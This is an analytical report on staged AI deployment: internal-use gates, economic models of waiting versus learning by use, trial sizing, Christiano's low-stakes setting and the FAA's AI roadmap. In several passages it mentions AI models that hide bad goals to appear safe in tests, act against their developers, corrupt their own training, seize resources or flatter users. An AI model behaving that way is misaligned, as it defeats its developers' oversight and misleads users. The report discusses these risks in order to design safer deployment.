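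OpenAI had announced part of this gate in advance. In August it wrote that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but it gave no score that a model had to reach. In September it confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). So the company had a standard and enforced it at some commercial cost, but outsiders could not tell how far short the model fell. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Without a published bar, it is hard to say whether this version met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed.

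### Use inside a laboratory is also a stage

OpenAI's staff ran GPT-6.1 Astra, although it never reached the public. Internal use like this can be a later stage than public release if stages are ranked by the model's powers and the stakes rather than by number of users. An internal model may have powers that no customer would give it, such as access to the company's code, its computers and the training of its next model.

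METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that developers should test for dangerous capabilities earlier, not only just before release, because staff could misuse a powerful model, the model could act against the company's wishes, and thieves could steal the weights even if nobody was using the model. Amos Toh's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) likewise argues that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view.

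*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, goes further and warns that a gate at public release may do harm if there is none before internal use. Its example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company began to use internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released to the general public four months later. The essay argues that a company uses its newest model to help build the next one, so if the newest model has bad goals, its successor may have them too and may be clever enough to appear safe in tests. By the time the successor reaches the public gate, competition and the model's usefulness will also put pressure on the company to release it. On this argument, the earlier decision to let the first model do AI research was the one that mattered.

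The author would prefer companies to use new models in lower-stakes settings before using them for internal AI research, and thinks that models able to automate that research should ideally go to the public first. This order risks giving criminals and rivals access to a powerful model. The author takes both this danger and the danger of internal use seriously, and concedes that internal use can help a company judge a model's alignment. The full argument depends on models that could take over from their makers, which many people doubt will exist soon. A more modest version, which doesn't need that premise, is that a model should pass a test before it is allowed to change a company's code, whoever its users are.

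OpenAI introduced controls of this kind in August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Research work that ran code or used online tools could resume only after a separate check of each workload, and safety research had priority in the move to the new secure systems. These stages allow work to be paused and resumed, but the hold on the largest run has a common gap, because OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" without stating how much. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had given no date for resuming the run.

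One proposed remedy is a minimum testing period before a laboratory uses a new model internally. A fixed period is easy to check, since an auditor needs only two dates, and it protects testers from managers who want the model sooner. But a company could comply by leaving the model idle for a month and gather no evidence about it. The rule would also have to define internal use, because testing a model means running it, and specify whether each version produced during training starts a new period.

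Even a well-run testing period can miss rare failures. Suppose testers give a model 10,000 tasks a day for 20 business days and see no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000. If the laboratory's staff later give the model a million tasks a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean about 15 failures a day. Testing can catch common faults before they do damage, but staff have to keep monitoring afterwards to catch rare ones.

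### Who gets access first, and who chooses

Every restricted stage withholds a tool from some people who want it. OpenAI raised this objection to its own preview of GPT-5.6, arguing that such a process keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. A small hospital without access, for example, has to defend itself against the same attackers as a large company that has the tool.

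Google argues that its Fairwind partners should get early access because a model that finds security flaws is equally useful to criminals, so defenders need a head start. This is persuasive when people outside the partnership also benefit. For example, if a partner repairs a flaw in software that millions of people use, the small hospital is safer too. The argument is much less persuasive when a partner uses early access to write code faster than its competitors. A stage as short as 13 days limits that advantage, but the objection grows stronger with each month that a company extends a restriction.

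Early access can also be a burden. In the benefits office's trial, claimants in the first district bear the risk of a skewed model without having agreed to it. The office can choose the district at random, which is fairer than choosing the one with the fewest lawyers to challenge decisions. Random choice also gives better evidence, because a district that volunteers may have unusually careful officers.

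The GPT-5.6 preview also raised the question of whether officials should choose a company's customers. Stan reported that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", whereas OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government which partners were participating. A rejected customer could not have known whom to ask for a reason. Officials with the power to approve customers could favour a political ally or punish a critic, and a company that needs their approval for its next model is unlikely to complain.

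However, officials may know of threats that a company does not, and they answer to courts and elected politicians. A company that chooses alone also has biases, since it may prefer large customers or ones likely to praise its product. Neither side should choose without rules, so officials could publish the criteria, such as experience in cyber defence and secure computers, and let the company apply them. Officials should give anyone they turn down a written reason and a way to appeal, and their power to refuse should lapse on a fixed date unless they can point to a trial result that justifies keeping it.

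## When to wait and when to learn by deploying

Staged deployment assumes that an organisation should begin now, on a small scale. Sometimes it is better to wait for more information, and sometimes slow growth only delays the discovery of a fault. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, using forests and motorways as their early examples. Their recent models of AI lead to conflicting recommendations, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

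### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose the benefits office has used an AI system to transcribe a warehouse of paper files. If the office shreds the originals, it saves £100,000 a year in rent but cannot get them back. There is a 30% chance that the transcripts contain serious errors, in which case having the originals next year would be worth £500,000. An audit at the end of this year will show whether they do. This example ignores discounting and everything after next year.

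An ordinary cost-benefit calculation compares shredding now with keeping the paper for both years. Shredding saves £200,000 in rent and gives up an expected £150,000, a net gain of £50,000, so by this comparison the office should shred. But the office can also wait for the audit, then shred the paper if the transcripts are good and keep it if they aren't. There is a 70% chance that they are good, in which case the office saves one year's rent of £100,000, so waiting is worth £70,000. The option value of waiting is the £20,000 by which this exceeds the gain from shredding now.

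*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that this effect is general. Henry's example was a ring motorway that would destroy public forests around Paris. He proved that people who replace uncertain amounts with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. The office used an average in this way in its first calculation, when it valued the paper at £150,000.

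Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, restates the argument as a rule for acting now:

gain from acting a year earlier > chance of regret × size of the regret

The gain here is next year's rent of £100,000. The regret would be £400,000, because the office would lose paper worth £500,000 to save that rent. The expected regret is 30% of £400,000, or £120,000, which exceeds the gain, so the office should wait. If the rent were £150,000 a year, the gain would exceed the expected regret of £105,000 and the office should shred at once. Graham-Tomasi also proves that when somebody can develop part of a site and each further part brings a smaller benefit, the prospect of better information is a reason to develop less at first.

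Waiting is worthwhile only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is hard to undo and more information is coming. If another archive held copies of the files, the office could shred its own immediately. If no audit were coming, the office would learn nothing by waiting a year, and shredding now would again be the better choice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds that how much option value matters is an empirical question. It cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

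### A model in which time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the same idea to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one. The new one improves faster, but it may bring a disaster, in which it proves to have many harmful uses. Every sector still using it then suffers continuing damage in proportion to the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. Some sectors may be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that they harm learning.

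Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If *μ* is the current estimate of the probability that one is coming, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, then *μ* falls at a rate of *λμ*(1 − *μ*) a year while nothing happens. For example, if *λ* is 0.1, an estimate of 20% falls to about 8% after ten years without a disaster.

A sector should use the new technology if

*aN* − *O* > *μ* × *λ* × *v* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*k* − *a*)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

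| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *O* and *N* | Quality of the old and new technology | 1 and 1.2 |
| *a* | How productive the new technology is in this sector | 1 |
| *k* | Damage after a disaster, per unit of quality | 1.2 |
| *v* | Probability that the sector cannot switch back | 0.2 |
| *μ* | Belief that a disaster is coming | 0.2 |
| *λ* | Yearly rate at which it would arrive | 0.1 |
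| *ρ* | Yearly discount rate | 0.05 |
| *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ | Yearly growth in quality, old and new | 0.01 and 0.03 |

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now, which is 1.2 − 1, or 0.2 a year. On the right, *μ* × *λ* × *v* is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck, which is 0.004. The square brackets contain the loss if that happens. The sector loses the old technology's future output, worth 1/0.04, or 25 in today's terms. It also suffers damage that exceeds the new technology's output, which adds 0.2 × 1.2/0.02, or 12, to the loss. The expected loss is 0.004 × 37, or 0.148, which is less than 0.2, so the sector should adopt the new technology.

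| Damage factor *k* | Chance of being stuck *v* | Gain | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.148 | Adopt |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.580 | Wait |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.592 | Wait |

A technology that does moderate damage but is hard to abandon can therefore call for as much caution as one that does severe damage but is usually easy to abandon. In both "wait" cases, the decision changes to "adopt" after about six and a half years without a disaster. By then the belief has fallen below 12% and the new technology is further ahead of the old one. If the belief had stayed at 20%, better quality alone would have taken about 21 years to change the decision in the high-damage sector.

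Faster progress can be a reason to wait longer. If the new technology improved by 4.5% a year instead of 3%, the expected loss in the first row would almost double, to 0.292, and the sector should wait. The damage would also grow faster, and the benefits forgone during a short delay are small compared with those of a long and prosperous future. But this result holds only if the damage is larger than the technology's output. The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows that faster progress favours earlier adoption when the damage is smaller.

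With inputs the paper describes as reasonable, full adoption across the economy takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. These figures are illustrations more than forecasts. For instance, the starting belief of 20% is simply double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt too early. Suppose the damage factor is 3 but the company pays for only 1.2 of it. The company then faces the numbers in the first row of the table, so it adopts at once, although society would do better to wait. A tax of 0.432 a year on using the technology would raise the company's expected loss to 0.58 and correct its decision.

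Such a tax requires a regulator to know the damage in each sector fairly precisely. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a cruder policy that resembles risk tiers. Sectors below a damage threshold may adopt when they choose, while those above it must wait until a set date. The low-damage sectors go first because they have less to lose. Other sectors learn nothing from them in this model, since the belief falls with time whether or not anyone adopts.

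### A model in which only use reveals the danger

The economist Joshua Gans objects to that last assumption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes instead that harm becomes apparent only when people use the technology.

His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses the share *x* of the economy that adopts a new technology. Adoption brings a benefit *b* per period and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage *D*. The planner initially believes with probability *μ* that the technology is harmful, and discounts second-period results by a factor *β*. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals *x*. So if no harm appears, the planner can be certain the technology is safe only if the whole economy has adopted it.

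Let *b* be 1, *D* be 5 and *β* be 0.9. If nobody could learn anything, the planner should adopt whenever *μ* is below *b*/*D*, or 20%.

Suppose first that the planner can reverse adoption. Full adoption yields *b* − *μD* on average in the first period. The planner then knows the truth and continues only if the technology is safe, which adds *β*(1 − *μ*)*b*. The total is positive if

*μ* < (1 + *β*)*b* / (*D* + *βb*)

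which is 1.9/5.9, or about 32%. (The review copy of January 2024 prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the limit at 46%, but its own derivation leads to a plus.) Between 20% and 32%, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period for the sake of what it reveals.

If adoption is irreversible, the expected value of adopting a share *x* is

(*x* + *β*)(*b* − *μD*) + *βμ*(*D* − *b*) × *x*(1 − *x*)

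The first part is the value of adopting *x* now and everything later, regardless of the evidence. The second is the value of learning. With probability *μx* the technology is harmful and the planner finds out, and the remaining share, 1 − *x*, can then stay out and avoid a net loss of *D* − *b*. Learning is worth nothing if nobody adopts, because nothing comes to light. It is also worth nothing if everybody does, because it is too late to use the information. The best share is

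*x* = 1/2 + (*b* − *μD*) / (2*βμ*(*D* − *b*))

or full adoption if the formula gives more than 1. For a 15% chance of harm, this is 0.5 + 0.25/1.08, or about 73%.

| Chance of harm | Nothing to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 22% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

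If adoption is irreversible, the planner should adopt fully when the chance of harm is at most 12%, and partially when it is between 12% and about 23%. Above that, even the most informative level of adoption isn't worth the risk.

Economic Policy's summary for general readers, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, concludes that there is "no reason to delay" if harms surface only through use. That is right for the reversible case but too strong for the irreversible one, where the prospect of learning lowers first-period adoption from 100% to 73% at a 15% chance of harm.

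### Whether learning needs deployment

Gans uses the term "lab learning" for the process that Acemoglu and Lensman assume, in which the chance of detecting harm doesn't depend on how many people use the technology. To compare it with learning by deploying, suppose adoption is irreversible, the chance of harm is 15% and a laboratory has a 50% chance of detecting any harm during the first period. Waiting is worth 0.495 and full adoption 0.475, so the planner should wait. Full adoption would be better if the laboratory's chance of detecting harm were below about 46%.

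| How the planner can learn | Best share in the first period |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% |
| Only through use | 73% |
| In a laboratory with an even chance of detecting harm | 0% |

All three rows have the same benefit, damage and chance of harm, so two people can agree about how dangerous a technology is and still disagree about when to release it.

Neither paper measures how many harms laboratory tests can detect. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assume passive learning for simplicity, and defend the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without wide adoption. Gans thinks laboratory results carry over when the process under study stays the same after release, as with many drugs and building materials. He expects them to carry over less well when AI changes how people behave. For example, a chatbot that makes school assessment harder may discourage pupils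 at first but later give them new ways to learn, and a short test would detect only the first effect.

Companies have found some faults before deployment and others only afterward. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, before any customer used it. The company's flattering GPT-4o update reached the public, although a release test for flattery might have caught it. The simulator tests behind Boeing's rating of MCAS were too mild, and two crashes exposed the danger. These cases can't show whether faults are more often found before or after deployment, because a fault that a laboratory quietly fixes rarely becomes news.

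For a single project, the answer may differ from one fault to the next. The benefits office can look for a skew in the claims sorter by running it on old claims, or on copies of new ones, without affecting anybody. But it can't find out that way whether officers will stop reading the files after six months, or whether claimants will change what they write on their forms once they know that a model reads them. The office should list what it doesn't know and how it could find out each thing. It makes sense to postpone the launch for questions that a test can answer. For the rest, the office learns nothing by waiting, so it has to choose between a limited launch and no launch.

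### How large a trial should be

In Gans's reversible case, the planner adopts AI either everywhere or nowhere, because each extra user adds equally to the chance of discovering harm. His press article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) was more cautious, recommending more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) gives a reason for keeping experiments small. In the model, the first few users reveal the most. A trial with *n* users produces useful information with probability (*n*/*K*)ᶻ, where *K* is the number of users needed to guarantee it and *z* is between 0 and 1. If *K* is 10,000 and *z* is 0.5, a trial with 100 users has a 10% chance of producing useful information. If *z* is 0.1, the chance is 63%, and the trial is almost as good as a laboratory test.

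Suppose the benefits office serves 200,000 claimants and is considering a system that, on present evidence, would cause an average net loss of £100 for each person in the trial. An informative trial would let the office launch the system if it is good and drop it if it is bad, for an expected gain of £5 per claimant, or £1 million in all. *K* is 10,000 and *z* is 0.5.

| People in the trial | Chance of learning | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net value |
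|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | £100,000 | £10,000 | £90,000 |
| 625 | 25% | £250,000 | £62,500 | £187,500 |
| 2,500 | 50% | £500,000 | £250,000 | £250,000 |
| 10,000 | 100% | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 | £0 |

The best trial has 2,500 people. If the expected loss per person were £200 instead of £100, the best number would fall to 625. A supplier that bore only half of the £100 would choose 10,000 people, four times the best number, because it would ignore the half that falls on the participants.

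The calculation leaves out the fixed cost of running a trial and assumes that the office can withdraw the system afterwards. Under this model, if the expected benefit already exceeded the expected harm, the office would launch to everyone at once and withdraw the system later if necessary, which is a bad rule for irreversible failures.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, a restricted release of its model Claude Mythos, as an example of such a trial. Their analysis assumes that trial users are typical of all users, but hand-picked partners may not be. They propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a compulsory trial. If it requires a trial, it would then use the results to decide whether to permit a wider release, as at a gate in staged deployment.

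They prefer this to taxes or legal liability because developers may be more optimistic than the public, and a company that thinks harm is very unlikely won't worry much about paying for it. By contrast, Gans (2024) finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that liability after the fact often works better than bans in advance, because it makes companies take possible harm into account. Whether liability is enough therefore depends partly on how realistically companies judge the danger.

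The same paper by Gans compares two rival technologies and assumes that using one gives no information about the other. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being harmful. If everybody uses the first and no harm appears, the first is safe, but the second still has a 20% chance of being harmful. If half use each and no harm appears, each one's chance of being harmful falls to 11%. An office that tries two suppliers' systems learns less about each than it would about a single system, but it has a partly tested alternative if one fails.

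### What the models leave out

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, information arrives over time without any effort, but in an organisation somebody has to do the tests. If the benefits office postpones the claims sorter for a year and nobody examines it, the office will learn nothing about it in that time.

A quiet period is weaker evidence when some harm goes unnoticed, and so is a clean record in a trial. If people noticed only half of all disasters, ten quiet years would lower the belief in the earlier example from 20% to about 15% instead of 8%.

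The models also assume that harm ends when people withdraw the technology, but the harm from an eviction can continue. Suppose half of the first-period damage in Gans's example continued into the second period even after withdrawal. Full adoption would then be better than no adoption only up to a 23% chance of harm, compared with 32% in the original example. An office that can switch its software off within minutes may still be much closer to the irreversible case, because the harm can continue after the software is off.

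Both papers add up benefits and damage across society without accounting for how they are distributed. When the planner accepts an expected loss to learn, particular people suffer it, such as the claimants in the benefits office's first district. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that risk aversion and rules that prevent misuse could each greatly change their results. They leave for later work the possibility that a few sectors experiment on behalf of the rest.

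An organisation can often change the inputs to these formulas as well as its launch date. In the first model, reducing the chance of being stuck from 0.8 to 0.2 changes the decision from "wait" to "adopt". The office might achieve a similar reduction by keeping enough staff who can sort claims by hand. In the second model, reducing the damage from 5 to 3 makes full adoption the best choice at a 15% chance of harm, even if adoption is irreversible. The office might reduce the damage by making part payments to everyone in the fraud queue. Spending a few months on such changes may be more useful than just waiting.

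Finally, each model has a single planner, whereas real organisations can watch one another. A benefits office might let another region go first and learn from its mistakes. If every office waits, none learns anything, and Gans notes that countries face the same temptation. Competition can instead discourage waiting, since a company that waits may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Guerreiro and colleagues mention two recent papers on these problems. Lian and Schaab (2026) study how competition between countries affects their incentives to regulate. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) examine regulators who don't know how quickly companies learn, and find that such a regulator should limit the size of a trial and adjust the limit over time.

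## The argument for trying new methods on low-stakes projects first

An organisation with many projects has an option that the models of delay leave out. It can hold a new method back from some projects while it learns from using the method in others. The usual advice is to begin where mistakes do the least harm. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A new method can fail in ways that nobody has foreseen.
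2. Some of these failures appear only when people use the method for real work.
3. In a low-stakes project, such failures cost little and people can repair the damage.
4. What the organisation learns there carries over to safety-relevant projects.
5. Keeping the method out of safety-relevant projects in the meantime does less harm than the failures this avoids.

If all five hold, the organisation should try the method on low-stakes projects first.

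Suppose the new method is a checker, a second AI that reads the first one's output and either approves it or sends it back. In the notes tool, the checker would compare each summary with the recording. In the test writer, it would compare each score with the transcript, and a mistake could help a dangerous model pass the test. Showing that lessons from the notes tool hold for the test writer would take separate evidence. Of the argument's other premises, those about cost and delay are the most likely to be false.

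### Failures nobody has foreseen

Aircraft engineers usually list the ways each part could fail and work out the effects. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) warns that odd behaviour in AI "may not be identified, or even identifiable". An engineer can normally trace each piece of a design back to a requirement, but nobody can do that for the thousands of weights in a neural network.

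This premise never stops being true, because no number of months without a surprise proves that there won't be another. A cautious manager could therefore use it to keep the checker out of the test writer forever.

An estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing can help staff decide when to end a low-stakes trial. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the share of past observations that were the only one of their kind. If staff have logged 200 checker failures and 30 were one-offs, the chance that the next failure will be a new kind is about 15%. After 1,000 failures with ten one-offs, it is about 1%, and staff have little left to learn from the trial. The estimate doesn't measure how bad the next new kind would be, and it holds only while the checker keeps doing the same work.

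### Failures that appear only in use

Better tests could catch many faults, perhaps including GPT-4o's flattery, without involving users. If laboratory tests can find a fault, trying the method on meeting summaries is a slow substitute.

Real use supplies many cases that nobody thought to put in a test. Suppose the checker goes wrong when two speakers share a first name and talk over each other, which happens in one meeting in 5,000. A test on 500 recordings has about a 10% chance of including such a meeting. If the notes tool handles 1,000 meetings a week, it has about a 93% chance of encountering one within 13 weeks.

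Somebody still has to notice the fault and report it, which is less likely on a low-stakes project because people rarely report an error that does them no harm. The organisation could pay someone to compare 50 summaries a week with the recordings, but that person would have only a 12% chance of seeing the fault in 13 weeks, hardly better than the chance of finding it in the laboratory. A low-stakes trial is therefore much more informative when the users have a reason to complain.

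### Christiano's low-stakes setting

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. We care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If circumstances change and the system does badly for a while, its developers retrain it on the new cases before anything irreversible happens.

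The mathematics comes from online learning, in which a system makes a decision, finds out how good it was, adjusts and moves on to the next. Its regret is the total amount by which it does worse than some standard of comparison, here a model that behaves as people intend. Christiano's goal is to keep regret within a constant multiple of

*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

where *ρ* is the most that one decision can matter, *T* is the number of decisions, and *k* is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from an earlier one.

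A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the system has one dial, which runs from 0 to 1. The cost of a decision changes by at most £10 across the dial, and the cost curve is convex, meaning that it has no false bottoms where the system could get stuck. After each decision, the system turns the dial in the direction that would have cost less, by a step size *η* times the slope of the cost. Its regret is then at most

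1/(2*η*) + 100*ηT*/2

Smaller steps raise the first term, the cost of starting in the wrong place, but lower the second, the cost of overreacting to single cases. For 10,000 decisions, the best step size is 0.001. Each term is then £500, so the regret is at most £1,000, or £10 × √10,000.

| Decisions | Loss if every decision were as bad as possible | Bound on regret | Bound per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
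| 100 | £1,000 | £100 | £1 |
| 10,000 | £100,000 | £1,000 | 10p |
| 1,000,000 | £10 million | £10,000 | 1p |

Total regret can keep growing, but average regret per decision falls towards zero. If one decision could do £5 million of damage instead of £10, the bound on total regret after 10,000 decisions would be £500 million. The average would still fall, but few organisations would survive long enough to benefit.

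Slow feedback damages the guarantee just as much. The benefits office handles 200,000 claims a year, and the square root of 200,000 is about 447. If the constant is 1, then once *k* exceeds 447 the bound is larger than the loss from getting every claim wrong, so it guarantees nothing for that year. At about 550 claims a day, the office would have to discover mistakes and retrain the claims sorter within a day to stay under that limit, but an eviction takes more than 60 days to appear. Although each decision affects only one claimant, the claims sorter is still far from Christiano's setting.

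Christiano acknowledges that the assumption rules out AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, which many researchers consider the central danger. The proof covers convex loss functions, and he expects neural networks to behave similarly but can't prove it. The system also needs a good measure of each decision's value, which sometimes isn't known until years later. Serious danger can remain even when the assumption holds. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, and argues that things could still get steadily worse if people did not understand what the AI systems were doing.

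He assumes low stakes in order to isolate a research problem. If the stakes are low, researchers can set aside how a system behaves in unfamiliar situations and concentrate on finding a training objective that rewards the right behaviour. They would still have to deal with sudden catastrophes after solving that problem. The assumption is not a deployment policy, and it gives no reason to think that a method that works on meeting summaries will work on safety tests. An organisation can still use the two quantities to choose a project for a trial. A good choice is one where a single error does little harm (*ρ*) and people find out about it soon (*k*).

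### Small errors that add up

The third premise is easier to believe about a single error than about many errors in the same direction, which add up. Suppose the notes tool miscounts a colleague's contributions by one in every meeting. If the errors are random, with one too many as likely as one too few, they largely cancel out, and after 400 meetings the total is typically wrong by about 20. But if the tool misses one contribution every time because the colleague speaks quietly, the total is wrong by 400.

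No single summary in that series is worth correcting. But by the end of the year, a manager who remembers the meetings mainly through their summaries may be wrong about who did the work and promote the wrong person. Staff could correct any summary within minutes, but they could not easily undo the promotion. Continual retraining wouldn't help unless the training data showed that something was missing.

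A defender of the premise can rightly reply that such a project was never low-stakes, since severity counts everyone a failure affects. But a team then has to rate all the errors that could build up before anybody notices, so fewer projects will count as low-stakes. For the notes tool, the team could probably keep the harm minor by running a three-month trial and then comparing how often the summaries mention each person.

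### One component in thousands of minor projects

The premise can also fail when every project is minor but they all depend on the same part. Suppose an organisation adds the same checker to 3,000 small projects. In each project, the checker has a 1% chance of failing each year, and a failure would cost £2,000.

If every project has a different checker and they fail independently, about 30 projects fail each year, at a total cost of £60,000. If all of them use the same checker, none fail in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year all 3,000 fail together and the organisation loses £6 million. The expected harm is the same, but the worst failure is now larger than the payment stopper's.

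Repair also becomes harder as the number of failed projects grows. An IT team that can fix 20 projects a day would need 150 working days to fix 3,000. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

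The organisation should therefore give the shared checker its own risk tier, based on everything that depends on it. It should also avoid putting the checker into every minor project at once to collect evidence faster. A trial in 30 projects could reveal most of the common faults, and later updates could go to those 30 before the rest.

### When waiting is the riskier choice

The fifth premise can fail if the present method is already doing serious harm. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 letters a day, and 1,000 letters a year come from people about to lose their homes. Clerks read the post in order of arrival and are six weeks behind, so they reach 200 of the urgent ones too late each year. A new method would find the urgent letters and put them first. If it works, they will reach 50 a year too late. If it has a hidden fault, they will reach urgent letters too late at a rate of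 260 a year until somebody notices and the office returns to the old method.

The office should try the method elsewhere first if

(1 − *q*) × (*b* − *g*) × *w* < *q* × (*f* − *b*) × *d*

Here *q* is the chance of a hidden fault, and *b*, *g* and *f* are the yearly numbers of late letters under the present method, a good new method and a faulty one. The wait lasts *w* years, and a fault would go unnoticed for *d* years. The left side is the expected benefit the office gives up by waiting, and the right side is the expected harm it avoids. The formula assumes that the low-stakes trial would reveal any fault, which favors waiting.

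Let *q* be 20%, and let *w* and *d* both be one year. The second row shows an office with the same new method available, but with clerks who are nearly up to date.

| Present method | Late letters a year now | Extra late letters from waiting | Late letters avoided by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 200 | 120 | 12 | Start now |
| Working well | 60 | 8 | 40 | Wait |

Waiting is better in the office with the backlog only if the chance of a hidden fault exceeds 71%, whereas in the other office it is better once that chance exceeds about 5%. The case for "low-stakes first" can therefore depend more on the state of the old method than on the new one.

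This conclusion is uncertain because it depends on *f*, which is a guess about a failure that nobody has foreseen. If a fault could make all 1,000 urgent letters late, waiting would avoid 160 late letters and would be the better choice even with the backlog. The office can limit the damage by letting the system move at most 20 letters a day to the front of the queue, while clerks read everything else in order of arrival. Even a useless system would then delay the other post only slightly.

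A failing method is also a reason to act soon, but not necessarily to adopt the new method. If temporary clerks could clear the backlog within a month, the office would be in the second row and could afford to wait. The office should compare the new method with the best available alternative. It should also ask for a count of late letters, because a team that wants to launch has a motive to describe the present method as hopeless.

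When a project protects people from another danger, the effect of delaying it depends largely on whether that danger is delayed too. If the company keeps releasing models while it tries the checker on meeting summaries, the public relies on the weaker tests in the meantime. If it also holds back the models, the main losses are the company's money and whatever good the models would have done, and the fifth premise is far more plausible.

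### Running the new method beside the old one

An organisation can sometimes avoid the choice by running both methods on the same work and using only the old one's results. The new method receives every letter and records which ones it would have moved, but no clerk sees the record. The claims sorter's first stage worked this way, sorting copies of claims.

Most of the evidence comes from the letters on which the two methods disagree. If they disagree on 30 of 1,000 letters a day, a clerk who spends two minutes on each disagreement can judge all 30 in an hour. The clerk should also read a sample of the letters on which the methods agree, since both may be wrong in the same way.

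Running a system on the safety-relevant project itself, without acting on its output, produces evidence about that project, so the organisation relies much less on results carrying over from a low-stakes trial. The records cleaner is well suited to this because it could list the files it would delete, and staff could find its false matches without losing any medical letters. The company could likewise run the checker on the test writer's old transcripts, including ones from models with planted traits, while people still decided which models to release.

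A silent trial can't show whether officers would come to trust the new system too much, or what would happen if its proposed actions, such as stopping a payment, were carried out. During the trial, the organisation pays to run both methods and is still exposed to all the faults of the old one.

That last drawback can be hard to accept when the silent system flags a letter from a family facing eviction next week and the clerks won't reach it for six weeks. If the office leaves the letter where it is to keep the comparison clean, it lets the family down for the sake of data. The office should decide beforehand which flags a person will look at immediately, even though the trial will then not be completely silent.

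The opposite arrangement lets the new method act while a simpler system monitors it and takes over if the output goes outside set limits. The FAA calls this runtime assurance and lists it as a research topic. It also asks why the backup isn't in charge if it can guarantee safe performance. Often the reason is that the backup is safe but slow or crude, so the organisation wants it only for emergencies.

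### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA has made "low-stakes first" an explicit principle for AI in aircraft. It uses aviation's existing levels for the worst effect of a failure: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) and E (no safety effect). The FAA wants companies to build experience at the less severe levels before they apply AI at the more severe ones, and suggests experimental aircraft and small drones as early settings. Another reason it gives is that heavy requirements on minor functions would stop anyone from gaining that experience.

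Industry had its own interest in starting with lower-risk applications. FAA (2023) records that an advisory subcommittee asked for a phased plan that would "accelerate deployment for lower risk aviation applications".

Unlike Christiano's setting, the FAA's approach doesn't rely on continual retraining. A company may use data from flights to train a new version, but it has to show that each version is safe before anyone flies with it. The FAA treats systems that keep learning in service as a lower priority, and expected them to remain a research topic for more than three years.

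In one early project that followed this order closely, Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the company chose a level D function as a trial, and the FAA approved a method for showing that the network complies with the rules. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account. The network did not get lighter treatment for being a small part of a larger system.

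This mainly taught the FAA and Collins what evidence to ask for, such as how the company collected its training data and in what conditions the network should work. That knowledge is useful, but the benefit claimed in the numbered argument is the discovery of unforeseen failures in service.

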